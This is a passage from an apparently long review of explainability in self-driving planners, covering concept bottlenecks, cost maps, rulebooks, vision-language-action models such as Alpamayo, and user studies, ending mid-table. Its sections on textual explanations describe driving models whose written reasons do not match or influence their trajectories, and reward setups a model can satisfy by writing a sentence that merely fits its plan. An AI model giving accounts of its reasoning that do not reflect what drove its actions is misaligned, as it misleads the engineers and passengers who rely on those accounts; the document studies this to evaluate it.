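Accounts of the cause differ. MIT News reports that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". According to The Rundown AI's newsletter article *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, perception had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the experimental planner to take cyclists as input. Tomov also says that the car detected the cyclist properly. The repair depends on the cause, because engineers would need to train the detector further if it missed the cyclist, or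 connect its output to the planner if the planner never received it.

The low score fits both accounts. It would also fit a third, in which the planner handles cyclists well but the concept classifier fails to recognise them. In the main form of CW-Net, the last stage would then lose the information about the cyclist too, but in the parallel variant the car could drive correctly while its display was misleading. An engineer needs to distinguish these cases, though a driver can decide to slow down without doing so.

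### What the online studies measured

The preprint includes a study of 120 people that measured how strongly they agreed with a wrong explanation of the car's behaviour. Mean agreement was 5.46 without CW-Net's explanations and 3.37 with them. That is a large drop, but someone can reject a wrong explanation without knowing the right one.

The *Nature* version has different studies. The Rundown AI reports one with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another with 99 people, after excluding those who failed attention checks. In the larger study, people predicted the vehicle's behaviour better when they were given concept explanations than when they were given information about speed and steering, including during surprising events.

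The team recorded the public-road clips for the 99-person study while a person drove the car manually, so the clips show a human's driving rather than the planner's. A concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" may have helped simply by drawing attention to something on the road. The study is therefore useful evidence that people can read the display, but weaker evidence that they learned how the planner decides. The cone and cyclist tests address that question more directly, but with far fewer observations.

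None of the studies measured whether explanations prevent crashes. According to The Rundown AI, the project's web page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept with one type of planner and a limited set of scenarios. Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, and reading them takes a safety driver's eyes off the road.

### How far the claim of faithfulness reaches

Kenny calls CW-Net "causally faithful". Tomov goes further and writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking and the car can report which one. In the main form of CW-Net, this claim holds for the step from concept scores to the value of a trajectory, because the scores are the last stage's only input, but it does not extend to the steps before and after.

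An ordinary neural network still performs the step from scene to concept, and it made many errors in the preprint. The concept classifier had a precision of 23%, meaning that 23% of its alarms were correct, and a recall of 77%, meaning that it caught 77% of real cases. If a concept applied at 100 moments in a drive, a classifier with these figures would catch 77 of them and raise about 258 false alarms. Precision was 20% for "approaching stopped vehicle", 10% for a concept labelled CLOSE and zero for the cyclist concept. The phantom vehicle near the cone was therefore probably not an isolated error. The Rundown AI mentions errors in the *Nature* version's validation results but gives no rates.

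An explanation can thus be faithful to the planner's decision but wrong about the road. "The planner stopped because it registered a stopped vehicle" can be accurate even when the road is empty. Engineers looking for a fault want that explanation, but a passenger might take it to mean that a stopped vehicle was there.

Low precision also makes the percentages on the display unreliable as probabilities. If an alarm means a score above 50%, at least half of all alarms would be correct with calibrated scores. Precision was only 23%, so the scores behind the alarms would be too high on average, and a driver who saw "approaching stopped vehicle, 80%" could not take it as a four-in-five chance. The planner can still choose well with inflated scores, as long as worse trajectories score higher, but nobody can use the scores as q in a risk calculation until someone has checked them against outcomes.

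#### Concept leakage

A concept score can also carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, on two streets with a van at the kerb, a classifier might output 0.304 for "close to pedestrian" beside a school and 0.296 beside a warehouse. The dashboard would show 30% for both. If the last stage has learned to respond very differently to those two values, the car will slow by the school and hold its speed by the warehouse, and nobody will be able to tell from the display that the school caused it to slow.

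Concept scores can leak a lot of information. A score with three decimal places can take about 1,000 values, so five such scores have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Training can also favour leakage, because a network that must drive using only a handful of concepts can drive better if their decimals encode other information it needs. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that learned concepts do encode information beyond their definitions, and that the obvious remedies do not fully prevent this.

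CW-Net's reported accuracy gives some reason to suspect leakage. The preprint reports 94% to 95% for the component that ranks trajectories, which is surprisingly high if that component works from concepts with a precision of 23%. The cause may be harmless, because concept scores that are consistently too high can still put candidates in the right order, but leakage would produce the same pattern. An engineer could test for it by rounding every concept score to the nearest 10% before the last stage receives it. If the driving gets much worse, the planner was relying on differences that the display does not show.

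#### Whose reasons the display shows

The researchers trained CW-Net to copy an existing planner. When CW-Net chooses the trajectory, its concepts explain that choice. They explain the original planner's choice only to the extent that CW-Net copies it accurately, and the copy may fail in the unusual scenes that an investigator cares about. If a company used the original planner in its product and CW-Net only for demonstrations, it would be explaining a different system from the one its customers ride in.

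Tomov reports that the backup system did the braking in the cyclist test, so his statement that a concept triggers any braking cannot be right for that stop. The concept scores explained why the planner had planned to continue. A complete explanation of the vehicle's behaviour also needs a record of which component issued the final command and what plan it overruled.

### Planning with a cost map

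Zeng and colleagues proposed a different readable quantity in 2019, in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*. From lidar data and a map, their network detects objects, forecasts their movement, and assigns a cost to every place the car could be at each moment of the next few seconds. The planner then samples trajectories that the car could physically drive, adds up the costs along each one, and chooses the cheapest:

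cost(τ) = Σ over time steps t of C_t(position of τ at time t)

An engineer can draw C as a coloured map over the street. In the van scene, a band of high cost along the van's far corner would show that the planner avoids that area. The sum shows exactly how much that band contributed to rejecting a trajectory. Unlike a heat map from an attribution method, the cost map is part of how the planner chooses a trajectory.

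The map does not show why the band is there. The network may have inferred a hidden pedestrian or learned that human drivers keep away from vans. Training only pushes the recorded human trajectory to have a lower cost than the alternatives, by a larger margin for those that stray further from it or break traffic rules. The costs therefore have no natural unit. Adding 100 to every cell at one time step would not change any decision, because each trajectory passes through exactly one cell at that step. An auditor can compare two cells at the same time step, but cannot interpret a cost of 6 as a probability or a measure of injury.

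The planner in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat et al., 2020) brings the map closer to a statement of risk, because its costs depend on a forecast of where other road users will be. This partly separates the chance that a pedestrian will be somewhere from the weight the planner gives to driving there, which attribution methods could not do. Labelled recordings tie the forecasts to what happened. The weights come from human driving, so they reflect how the recorded drivers behaved rather than an explicit decision about harm. The part that turns sensor data into forecasts remains a black box.

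Neither design obviously reduced performance when it was introduced. Zeng and colleagues reported safer plans on recorded driving than those of all the planners they compared. Sadat and colleagues reported the same kind of advantage on recordings and in closed-loop simulation. Those comparisons are with planners from 2020 or earlier, so they do not establish how a cost map would affect the performance of a current end-to-end model.

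### Explaining by simulated futures

Some planners can be read because they reason explicitly about what everyone on the road is trying to do. Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning (IGP2), which Albrecht and colleagues published in 2021, begins with the possible goals of each nearby vehicle, such as turning left or going straight on. For each goal, it compares the best route from the vehicle's starting point with the best route that includes what the vehicle has actually done so far. The more the observed behaviour would have cost a driver with that goal, the less likely the goal becomes:

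P(goal) ∝ (prior probability) × e^(−β × extra cost)

Suppose an oncoming car slows before a junction. Slowing adds no cost for a driver who means to turn, but adds 3 for one who means to go straight on. With β = 1 and equal priors, the two goals have relative weights of 1 and 0.05, so the probability of a turn is about 95%. An engineer can follow every step and can also see the assumption that drivers act sensibly. The calculation would give the same 95% for a driver who slowed to read a street sign.

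IGP2 then searches over its own manoeuvres. It draws goals and paths for the other vehicles at random according to these probabilities, simulates what would happen if it continued, waited or changed lane, and records the average result for each option. The reward has separate terms for factors such as time and comfort.

A search of this kind may simulate hundreds of futures, too many for anyone to read. Gyevnar and colleagues developed Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent Systems (CEMA) in 2024 to summarise them. To answer "Why did you change lane?", CEMA goes back to a moment before the manoeuvre and simulates many slightly different continuations. The car changes lane again in some but not in others. CEMA then looks for the events that best separate the two groups, such as the vehicle ahead slowing down, and compares the reward terms between them. The answer can give both a cause in traffic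 and a purpose, such as saving time.

CEMA needs only a model that can simulate how a situation could unfold, so it could in principle explain other planners' decisions. Its explanations can be no better than that simulation. If simulated pedestrians never step out from behind vans, CEMA will not identify a hidden pedestrian as a reason for slowing.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) addresses questions of the form "Why this plan and not that one?" for systems that combine discrete choices with continuous motion. The method requires the plan to include the user's alternative, plans again, and compares the two results. For the van, an engineer could forbid the planner from slowing down and compare the best remaining plan with the original. No algorithm can determine whether a plan exists for every problem of this type, so a failed search does not prove that there is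 none. Sarwar therefore adds a separate method for proving, within set bounds, that no plan exists.

All these methods start from a description of the scene, so the perception that produces it remains opaque. They also limit the planner to a short list of manoeuvres, so it cannot use one that its designers left out. Albrecht and colleagues reported shorter driving times in four simulated urban scenarios. This result is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a comparison with a strong learned planner on busy streets would be.

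### Ranked rules and traffic law

Another approach expresses a planner's reasons as rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys attempts to write traffic law in temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. A program can then check a planned trajectory against each rule before the car drives it.

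One version, signal temporal logic, also measures how comfortably the car complies. For a rule that the gap to the car in front must always be at least d_min, the measure is

robustness = the smallest value of (gap − d_min) over the period

If the required gap is 20 metres and the planned gaps are 26, 23 and 21 metres, the robustness is 1 metre. If the last gap were 18 metres, the robustness would be −2 metres, meaning the plan would break the rule by 2 metres. An investigator can check this number by measuring the gaps in a recording.

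Legal texts rarely give a value for d_min. German law requires a "sufficient" distance, which researchers formalised using advice from legal experts, court decisions and the custom of keeping half the speedometer reading in metres. At 50 km/h that is 25 metres. With the values chosen earlier, the RSS formula gave 22.8 metres at the same speed, so a car with a gap of 24 metres would satisfy the RSS rule but break the half-speedometer rule. Other teams have taken thresholds from statistics of human driving or allowed a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match enforcement. All of these readable choices are policy decisions made by engineers.

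Rules also conflict, so a rulebook ranks them, and the planner breaks a less important rule to keep a more important one. The survey describes a scheme by Censi and colleagues that ranks avoiding harm to pedestrians above traffic law, and traffic law above local customs such as merging in turn.

Suppose a planner's rulebook has three rules, in order of priority: keep 1.5 metres from pedestrians, don't cross a solid line, and don't stop unnecessarily. Passing within the lane would leave 0.9 metres and break the first rule. Passing across the line would break the second. The planner stops, which breaks only the third, and the log can record that ranking as the reason. The ranking uses no weights, and a regulator can dispute the order without knowing any machine learning.

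All this assumes that the patch is a pedestrian. If perception labels it a bin, the top rule does not apply, the car passes within its lane, and the log correctly shows no broken rule. A ranking also handles probability badly. If the top rule were to minimise the chance of hitting someone, even a tiny reduction in that chance would outweigh any delay, and the car would hardly move. Designers can avoid this by applying the rule only when q exceeds some threshold, but then the car's choice depends on the threshold, which the ranking does not explain.

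Manas and colleagues report that most research covers only part of traffic law, such as the rules for motorway driving. Rules vary between countries and have many exceptions. One framework attaches exceptions to each base rule, so that a car may cross a solid line with caution to pass a stalled vehicle and can log the crossing as permitted. Some recent systems use a language model to interpret the law for the planner and explain the result in words, but the model may produce rules that don't exist or get exceptions wrong.

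According to the survey, rules are likely to reduce performance when strict compliance holds up traffic. For example, a car that never edges forward at a four-way stop could wait there indefinitely because human drivers expect some assertiveness. The survey gives no general figure for how much performance is lost.

### Decision trees that imitate a planner

Engineers can also fit a surrogate decision tree to a planner's recorded decisions, much as Ponn and colleagues did with a detector's scores. For the van scene, one branch might read "if the pedestrian score is above 0.04 and the distance is under 20 metres, slow". The tree doesn't affect driving performance because the original planner still controls the car.

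The tree's weakness is that it can disagree with the planner. Suppose it agrees in 99% of 10,000 recorded scenes, and 60 of those 10,000 scenes involve a half-hidden pedestrian. The 100 scenes where it disagrees could include all 60. Engineers would have to measure agreement separately in the dangerous scenes, where they have the fewest examples. Making the tree larger improves the match but makes it harder to read, since a tree that applies ten tests in a row can have up to 1,024 branches.

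Even a tree that matched the planner perfectly would reproduce only its behaviour, not its reasons. The threshold of 0.04 in the example might come from a planner that weighs probability against harm, or from one that learned to copy cautious drivers. Engineers can remove this doubt by letting the tree drive, since its tests are then the real reasons for the car's decisions. They would then have to accept the loss of any driving ability the tree failed to copy. A loss that is small on the recordings may be larger in traffic, because the tree's small errors can carry the car into situations that the original planner never entered, for which the tree has no examples to imitate.

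## Can a driving model that explains itself in words be believed?

Concept layers, cost maps and ranked rules all restrict how a planner reaches its decision. Some recent driving models have no such restriction and instead generate a sentence with each trajectory, such as "Slow down because a pedestrian may step out from behind the van". Anyone can read that sentence, and nobody has to choose a list of concepts in advance. But a network trained to write convincing sentences about driving can produce one even when the reason it gives had no influence on the trajectory.

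### Captions from human commentary

The earliest self-explaining driving models produced captions. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) used one network to control a car and a second to describe its actions in words. They distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal workings, from rationalisations, which draw only on its output. For the introspective version, they trained the caption network to attend to the same parts of the video as the controller. This link between the explanation and the controller is not fully reliable, because attention can miss objects that a plan depends on.

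The captions came from a dataset they built, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), which has more than 77 hours of dashcam footage in 6,984 videos, according to *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023). Annotators wrote what the car did in one box and why in another. *X-Blocks* (2026) reports 16,392 explanations in a processed version, averaging 13.8 words each. People were driving the cars in these videos, so the captions are onlookers' rationalisations, like those in the datasets Omeiza and colleagues described. Kuznietsov and colleagues report that text explanations in a later extension of this data increased trust, although the explanations did not necessarily correlate with the decisions.

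### How Alpamayo links its text to its driving

A vision-language-action model is a single system that takes in camera images and generates both text and a trajectory. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and driving software, describes one in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Its developers trained it in three stages:

1. They took a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about pictures, and trained it to predict how human drivers would accelerate and steer over the next six seconds or so.
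2. They trained it on 700,000 video segments, each with a short text that links a driving decision to its causes.
3. They used reinforcement learning. The model generated several texts and trajectories for the same scene, and training favoured those that scored best.

The texts in the second stage follow stricter rules than the BDD-X captions. Each names at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a fixed list that includes yielding and nudging to one side. The causes must appear in the two seconds of video before the decision, so no label can give a cause the driver had not yet encountered. People checked roughly a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 generated most of the rest. But the labeller, whether a person or a model, still sees what the driver did over the following six seconds and then explains it as an outside observer.

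On the road, Alpamayo-R1 generates about 40 tokens of text, which are words or pieces of words. A separate decoder then computes the trajectory from the network's internal record of the images, the car's recent motion and the text. Unlike the last stage of CW-Net, which receives only concept scores, this decoder also has information from the images, so the trajectory might not depend on the text at all. Generating the text takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds Alpamayo-R1 needs for each plan.

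Training on written reasons seems to improve the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% for a version trained on the same recordings without the reasons. But learning to write about causes may give the network a better internal description of the road, which would help the decoder whatever the sentence contained. The result therefore doesn't show that any particular sentence influenced a trajectory.

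### What a test has to show

A researcher can compare the sentence beside the van with the images to check whether it describes the scene correctly, and with the trajectory to check whether the car slows. To test whether the sentence contributed to the slowing, the researcher has to replace it, keep the images the same and see whether the trajectory changes.

A model could pass both comparisons and still fail when the researcher replaces the sentence. It may have learned from human drivers to slow beside every parked van, and separately learned to write about pedestrians there. Its sentence would often be true and match the braking, but the car would slow just as much if the sentence read "Keep speed because the road is clear".

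### Answers without images

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether the answers of 12 vision-language models depend on the scene. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes. The models answered with clean images, with images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a failed camera, and with no images. They did about as well without images as with clean ones, because they produced plausible answers from general knowledge and the wording of the questions. The models acknowledged that an image was degraded only when asked about it directly.

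Poor test data had helped to hide this. In the dataset that supplied the questions, a model could get 78.6% of those about the car's own next movement right by always answering "going straight". Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench. They tested models on answering questions, not on driving, and newer models have since appeared, so the result is mainly a warning about how researchers score written explanations.

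A test of newer driving models was more encouraging. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) identified the object that each model's text gave as its reason, such as a stopped truck. They erased the object, its shadow and its reflections from the camera images, then ran the model again. They prepared edits for 425 objects across three models, and the new texts no longer cited the missing objects, so the text does respond to what the cameras record. However, the test covers only objects that the text mentioned. If a plan also depended on a cyclist whom the text left out, erasing the truck would not reveal it.

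Models do worse when they have to distinguish the causes of a driving decision from the rest of the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts what is visible by its effect on the car. A green light may be the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked car may have no effect. The benchmark tested ten driving models and three general ones with 7,285 questions about such differences. The best model scored 70.6%, and four scored below the 45.8% expected from guessing. Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1, scored 36.9%, about 34 points below the general model it was paired with. Unreadable answers counted as wrong, so trouble with the answer format may partly explain some of the low scores.

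Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's accuracy on these questions and its trajectory error, but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. In a more direct test, they asked the models to plan for a scene changed in words, for example by turning the light red. Most models either kept close to their original trajectory or overreacted. Alpamayo-1.5's average distance from the reference path rose from 1.3 metres in the original scenes to 2.7 metres when the question described such a change.

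### When the text and the steering disagree

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether models steer in the direction their own text gives. For every scene in which the text specified left or right, they recorded which side the planned path ended on. AutoVLA, which generates its trajectory as a continuation of its text, matched in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. The two Alpamayo models did no better than chance, with Alpamayo-1.5 matching in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121.

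The measure is probably unfair to the Alpamayo models. Many of their texts describe a nudge, which NVIDIA defines as a temporary shift within the lane or briefly across its line. A car that nudges right around a truck and then returns can end up on either side of its original line of travel, especially if the road bends. By contrast, AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests turns and lane changes, which the end of a path captures well.

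Some contradictions are harder to dismiss. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 generated "Nudge right" because of a stopped truck on the left. After the researchers erased the key object, the text changed to a nudge left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed nearly the same, so at most one of the texts can describe it accurately.

### Replacing the sentence

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the text has any effect by keeping the images fixed, replacing the model's text with an edited version and letting the model compute a new trajectory. In one example, they changed "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" to a statement that the path was clear and the car should keep its speed. Researchers had already edited the written reasoning of general language models in this way, usually to see whether the final answer changed. Because a trajectory can change by any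 amount, Manalu and colleagues measured the average distance between the old path and the new one.

Rewording that keeps the meaning can still shift the path slightly, so the researchers also tested a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
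|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 0.02 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 0.11 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 0.04 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 0.60 m | 3.28 m |

Deleting their text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Replacing the text with rows of dots had nearly the same effect as deleting it, so these planners seem to depend more on having ordinary text in that position than on its content. This is unsurprising for ORION, whose planner works from an internal code rather than the words. AutoVLA is more instructive because it had the best match between stated and actual direction, yet negating its stated decision barely changed its path.

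Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of its text in every version of the test. Rewriting its written decision moved the path 19% as far as blanking the cameras did, and moved the end of the path by about 2 metres. The 19% doesn't measure the text's share of the driving decision, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change that would have been rare in training.

Chembu and colleagues got a different result for the same model. When they replaced its text with rationales that prescribed incompatible behaviours, its trajectory did not change. But they tested one scene, while Manalu and colleagues used 349 driving events and three random seeds, so the larger test deserves more weight. The text may matter only in some scenes, which an average would not show.

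A planner can also be right to respond only slightly to false text. If the text wrongly states that the crossing is clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should still brake. A planner that followed its text completely would give engineers a faithful explanation, but every mistake in the text would carry over into the driving. Letting the decoder use the images directly gives some protection against such mistakes but makes the explanation less faithful.

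The edits also never changed only the stated reason, which is the part of the sentence an investigator most needs. For example, none kept "slow down" but replaced a pedestrian with a speed bump as the cause. All of them changed the decision, sometimes along with its cause, so they show at most that words such as "nudge right" affect the path. If changing only the reason left the trajectory the same, the sentence would be working as an instruction, and the stated reason would not be affecting the path.

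### What training for consistency leaves open

Developers can argue that a weak link between a model's explanation and its driving is a training problem, and NVIDIA's experiments partly support this. In the reinforcement-learning stage, a program converts each trajectory into simple manoeuvres and compares them with the behaviour described in the explanation. The driving model gets a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A separate AI model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label.

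On a small version of Alpamayo-R1, rewarding only good reasoning raised the average reasoning grade from 3.1 to 4.5, but the text described the driving less accurately, with the consistency score falling from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding the consistency reward raised that score to 0.85 and kept the grade at 4.5. The trajectories also came closer to those of human drivers.

The replacement tests support the same conclusion. According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models they tested differ only in the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, which Alpamayo-1.5 had and the released Alpamayo-R1 did not. When the researchers negated the decision, the path moved by 0.60 metres in Alpamayo-1.5 and 0.10 metres in Alpamayo-R1. This is the best evidence so far that training can make the text affect the path, although it doesn't isolate the effect of the consistency reward.

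A match between text and trajectory still doesn't show whether one produced the other, or which came first. The model can earn the reward by planning from the images and learning to write a sentence that fits the plan. The reward also depends on the manoeuvre, not the stated reason, so "slow down for the pedestrian" and "slow down for the speed bump" score the same if the car slows. The separate grade covers reasons, but it measures agreement with the labeller's account of what a human driver did.

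Other training results are less favourable. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with different kinds of information removed. According to Manalu and colleagues' summary, the models could still plan well without written reasoning or even images, but planned worse without the background facts supplied as text. Song and colleagues found that this disconnect between reasoning and planning persisted after reinforcement learning. But their rewards covered only position, speed and answer format, not whether the reasoning matched the plan, so the result doesn't contradict NVIDIA's.

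DataNorth's *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving* reports that the newest model in the family was released on 5 August 2026. NVIDIA recommends using the model's reasoning text to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. In the company's technical post, the model scores 0.433 for reasoning on NVIDIA's own benchmark, compared with 0.414 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 0.502 for GPT-5.5, a general model that doesn't drive. Such a diagnosis would need evidence from tests that replace the text, but the post includes none.

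### What "may" stands for

The only word about probability in the sentence beside the van is "may". That word fits both the 10% chance of a pedestrian at which the planner slowed in the earlier example and the 2% chance at which it held its speed.

Alpamayo-R1's labelling scheme comes close to recording this kind of doubt. Labellers can mark an important object's uncertainty as low or high when they have to forecast its behaviour or can't see it fully, but the scheme doesn't tie either level to a frequency. In one published label, the car "will likely proceed" after yielding at a junction. A model trained on such labels learns when a labeller would write "likely", which depends on the labeller's habits as well as on the odds.

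The network computes a probability for every word it generates, but this is the chance that the word comes next in the sentence. A value of 0.9 for "may" means that the word fits there, and the pedestrian could still be very unlikely to move. Alpamayo can also generate several trajectories for one scene. If two out of ten brake, the 20% mostly reflects how often human drivers braked in similar scenes, adjusted by the rewards used later in training, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a pedestrian is there.

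Engineers could check the words against outcomes, as they check a detector's scores. If a model generated "may step out" at 1,000 moments and a pedestrian stepped out at 30 of them (invented figures), the phrase would correspond to a probability of about 3%. They could also change "may" to "is unlikely to", keep the rest of the sentence, and see whether the car slowed less. No published study of a driving model appears to have done either test. The closest evidence is discouraging. Chembu and colleagues had two AI models grade written explanations from 13 models on several qualities. All 13, including the three general ones, scored lowest on recognising the conditions on which their answers depended, with an average of 0.54 out of 2.

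The text reveals even less about how the model weighs harm. Reinforcement learning trains Alpamayo-R1 on explicit trade-offs, with a trajectory reward that combines distance from the human driver's path, a penalty for hitting an obstacle and a penalty for jerky motion, each with its own weight. None of these weights appears in the model's written explanation. The collision penalty depends only on whether the planned path hits something, so a child and a bin count the same. The training labels give the chosen manoeuvre and its causes but have no place for rejected options, so the model has few examples that could teach it to write, for instance, that holding speed would have saved two seconds but risked a life.

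## Do explanations help people understand the car?

A faithful explanation of why the car slowed beside the van is of little use if its reader learns nothing from it. Researchers test this by giving people explanations and measuring one or more of four outcomes:

- Satisfaction: does the person find the explanation clear, complete or helpful?
- Trust: is the person more willing to rely on the car?
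- Prediction: can the person tell what the car will do next?
- Fault-finding: can the person identify what went wrong, and in which part of the system?

Only prediction and fault-finding show whether people understand the car, because researchers can check their answers against what the car does or against a known fault. Suppose the car slows beside every parked van, but its display always reads "Slowing for a pedestrian". A passenger may like that explanation and feel safer, but will probably give the wrong answer if asked what the car will do beside a van with nobody near it. People can even be satisfied with explanations that contain no real information. *A transparency paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Eiband and colleagues in which such placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones.

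People can also learn to predict a car by watching it, without any explanation. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), people who drove with partial automation often based their sense of understanding on how predictable the car was, and some credited the familiarity gained during the experiment. A fair test of explanations therefore needs a comparison group that spends as long with the car but gets none.

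Someone who correctly predicts what the car will do may still not know how it weighs risk, because planners with different probabilities and penalties can behave identically. Finding faults is a harder test of an engineer's understanding than predicting the car's behavior.

### When liking and understanding diverge

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) measured satisfaction, trust and prediction in the same people. In an online experiment, 101 UK residents studied 24 illustrated scenarios involving a self-driving car. These covered ordinary driving, near misses, collisions and encounters with emergency vehicles. Omeiza had the traffic keep to the right and invented road signs so that participants could not rely on their own driving experience.

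Four groups saw the same scenarios with different captions. "What" captions gave only the car's action, and "why" captions added a reason. "Why not" captions explained why the car hadn't done something else, for example that it couldn't continue because a vehicle had pulled out of a side road. "What if" captions described what would follow from an action.

The participants then took a 30-question quiz about scenarios without captions. Ten questions asked what the car would do next, ten asked who had or hadn't broken a traffic rule, and ten asked which statement best fitted the scene. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would give an average score of 7.5.

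| Captions | Participants | Quiz score (out of 30) | Rating of the explanations (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 26 | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| Why | 27 | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| Why not | 24 | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| What if | 24 | 15.5 | 3.25 |

The difference of 4.1 questions between the "why not" and "what" groups is large, at about 1.1 standard deviations. The thesis's test statistics imply that caption type accounts for about 20% of the variation in total scores and 11% of that on the prediction questions. The "why not" group did significantly better on prediction than each of the other groups.

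However, the "why" group gave its explanations the highest ratings. Across all participants, the correlation between ratings and quiz scores was only 0.19, just short of statistical significance, and quiz scores had almost no correlation with changes in trust (0.04). Trust mostly fell during the experiment, perhaps because some scenarios ended in collisions. Someone who has just learned that a car can crash may be right to trust it less. A company that chose between these captions by customer preference would have picked "why" and lost some of the understanding that "why not" gave.

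The "why not" captions may have had an unfair advantage for near misses and collisions, because their template called for an emphatic statement of the relevant road rule and the quiz was partly about rules. But for emergency vehicles, the "why" and "why not" templates called for the same information, and the "why not" group still did significantly better. The contrast with another action therefore seems to help in itself. It would help an engineer too, because explaining why the car didn't hold its speed beside the van involves an alternative that the chosen trajectory doesn't record.

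Every group in the experiment saw captions, so it compares kinds of explanation but doesn't show how much any of them helps beyond just watching the car. Omeiza wrote the captions by hand for an imaginary car that followed clear rules. People may learn much less from sentences that a driving model generates about itself, especially when those sentences don't match its decisions.

### Seeing what the car has detected

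*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with passengers in vehicles on real roads. A mixed-reality display added graphics to the passengers' view of their surroundings, showing what the system perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both, either all the time or only in risky traffic. Showing what the system perceived improved perceived usability, trust, safety and situation awareness without adding to passengers' mental burden, even though the display gave no reasons for the car's actions.

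Situation awareness means knowing what is nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Of these outcomes, it is the closest to understanding the car, but it is mainly an understanding of the traffic. A passenger who sees a box around a pedestrian knows that the system has detected someone, but not what the planner will do. In CW-Net's cyclist test, according to two accounts, the perception system detected a cyclist but the planner ignored the detection, so a display of detected objects would have falsely reassured the driver.

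*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) describes the study by Kim and colleagues as using a "wizard", an experimenter who plays the part of an automated system. This is a safe way to test a display in traffic, but it can't show whether passengers learn to predict a real planner.

### Too much information, or too late

Explanations take up attention, which matters most when a driver may have to take over. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* summarises a study by Koo and colleagues in which a continuous stream of explanations could overload drivers of partly automated cars and distract them from their main task. It also covers a study by Haspiel and colleagues in which drivers preferred to hear an explanation just before the car acted rather than afterwards. The passengers in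 the study by Kim and colleagues preferred explanations in risky situations to a constant display.

Wang, in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested 39 people in a simulator. They preferred more information, but the results suggest that it may have slowed their response to hazards. This is another reason not to judge an explanation by drivers' satisfaction. The slower responses don't mean that drivers understood the car less, though, since they may have understood it better and reacted late because they were reading.

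*Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in research by Avetisyan and colleagues. Explanations of what detected objects meant for the car's behaviour produced the most situational trust but also increased mental workload.

Rakotonirainy and colleagues propose using a driver's gaze to decide when to explain. When the car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation could be vital if the driver hasn't noticed the pedestrian, but otherwise it adds nothing and takes up attention. The idea is plausible but still needs testing, and a driver may look at something without understanding it. Rakotonirainy and colleagues also cite a review of 59 studies by Zhu and colleagues, which found that developers usually decide what explanations contain, with little involvement from users. A disappointing result may therefore mean only that the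 developers chose unhelpful content.

### Explanations that reveal errors

A detailed explanation can reveal a mistake that a vague one would hide. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues studied how passengers respond to such mistakes in a virtual-reality simulator. Each of 39 people took three rides of about four minutes and heard explanations of the car's actions. On one ride, the explanations were vague, with "road user" for a pedestrian and "traffic sign" for a traffic light. On the other two rides, they were detailed but included errors, such as "cyclist" for a pedestrian. One of these rides had an error in 1 of 22 explanations, and the other in 12 of 24. The researchers inserted the errors into the explanations, and the car drove correctly on every ride.

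| Ride | Felt safety (out of 7) | Anxiety (out of 7) | Wish to take over (out of 7) | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
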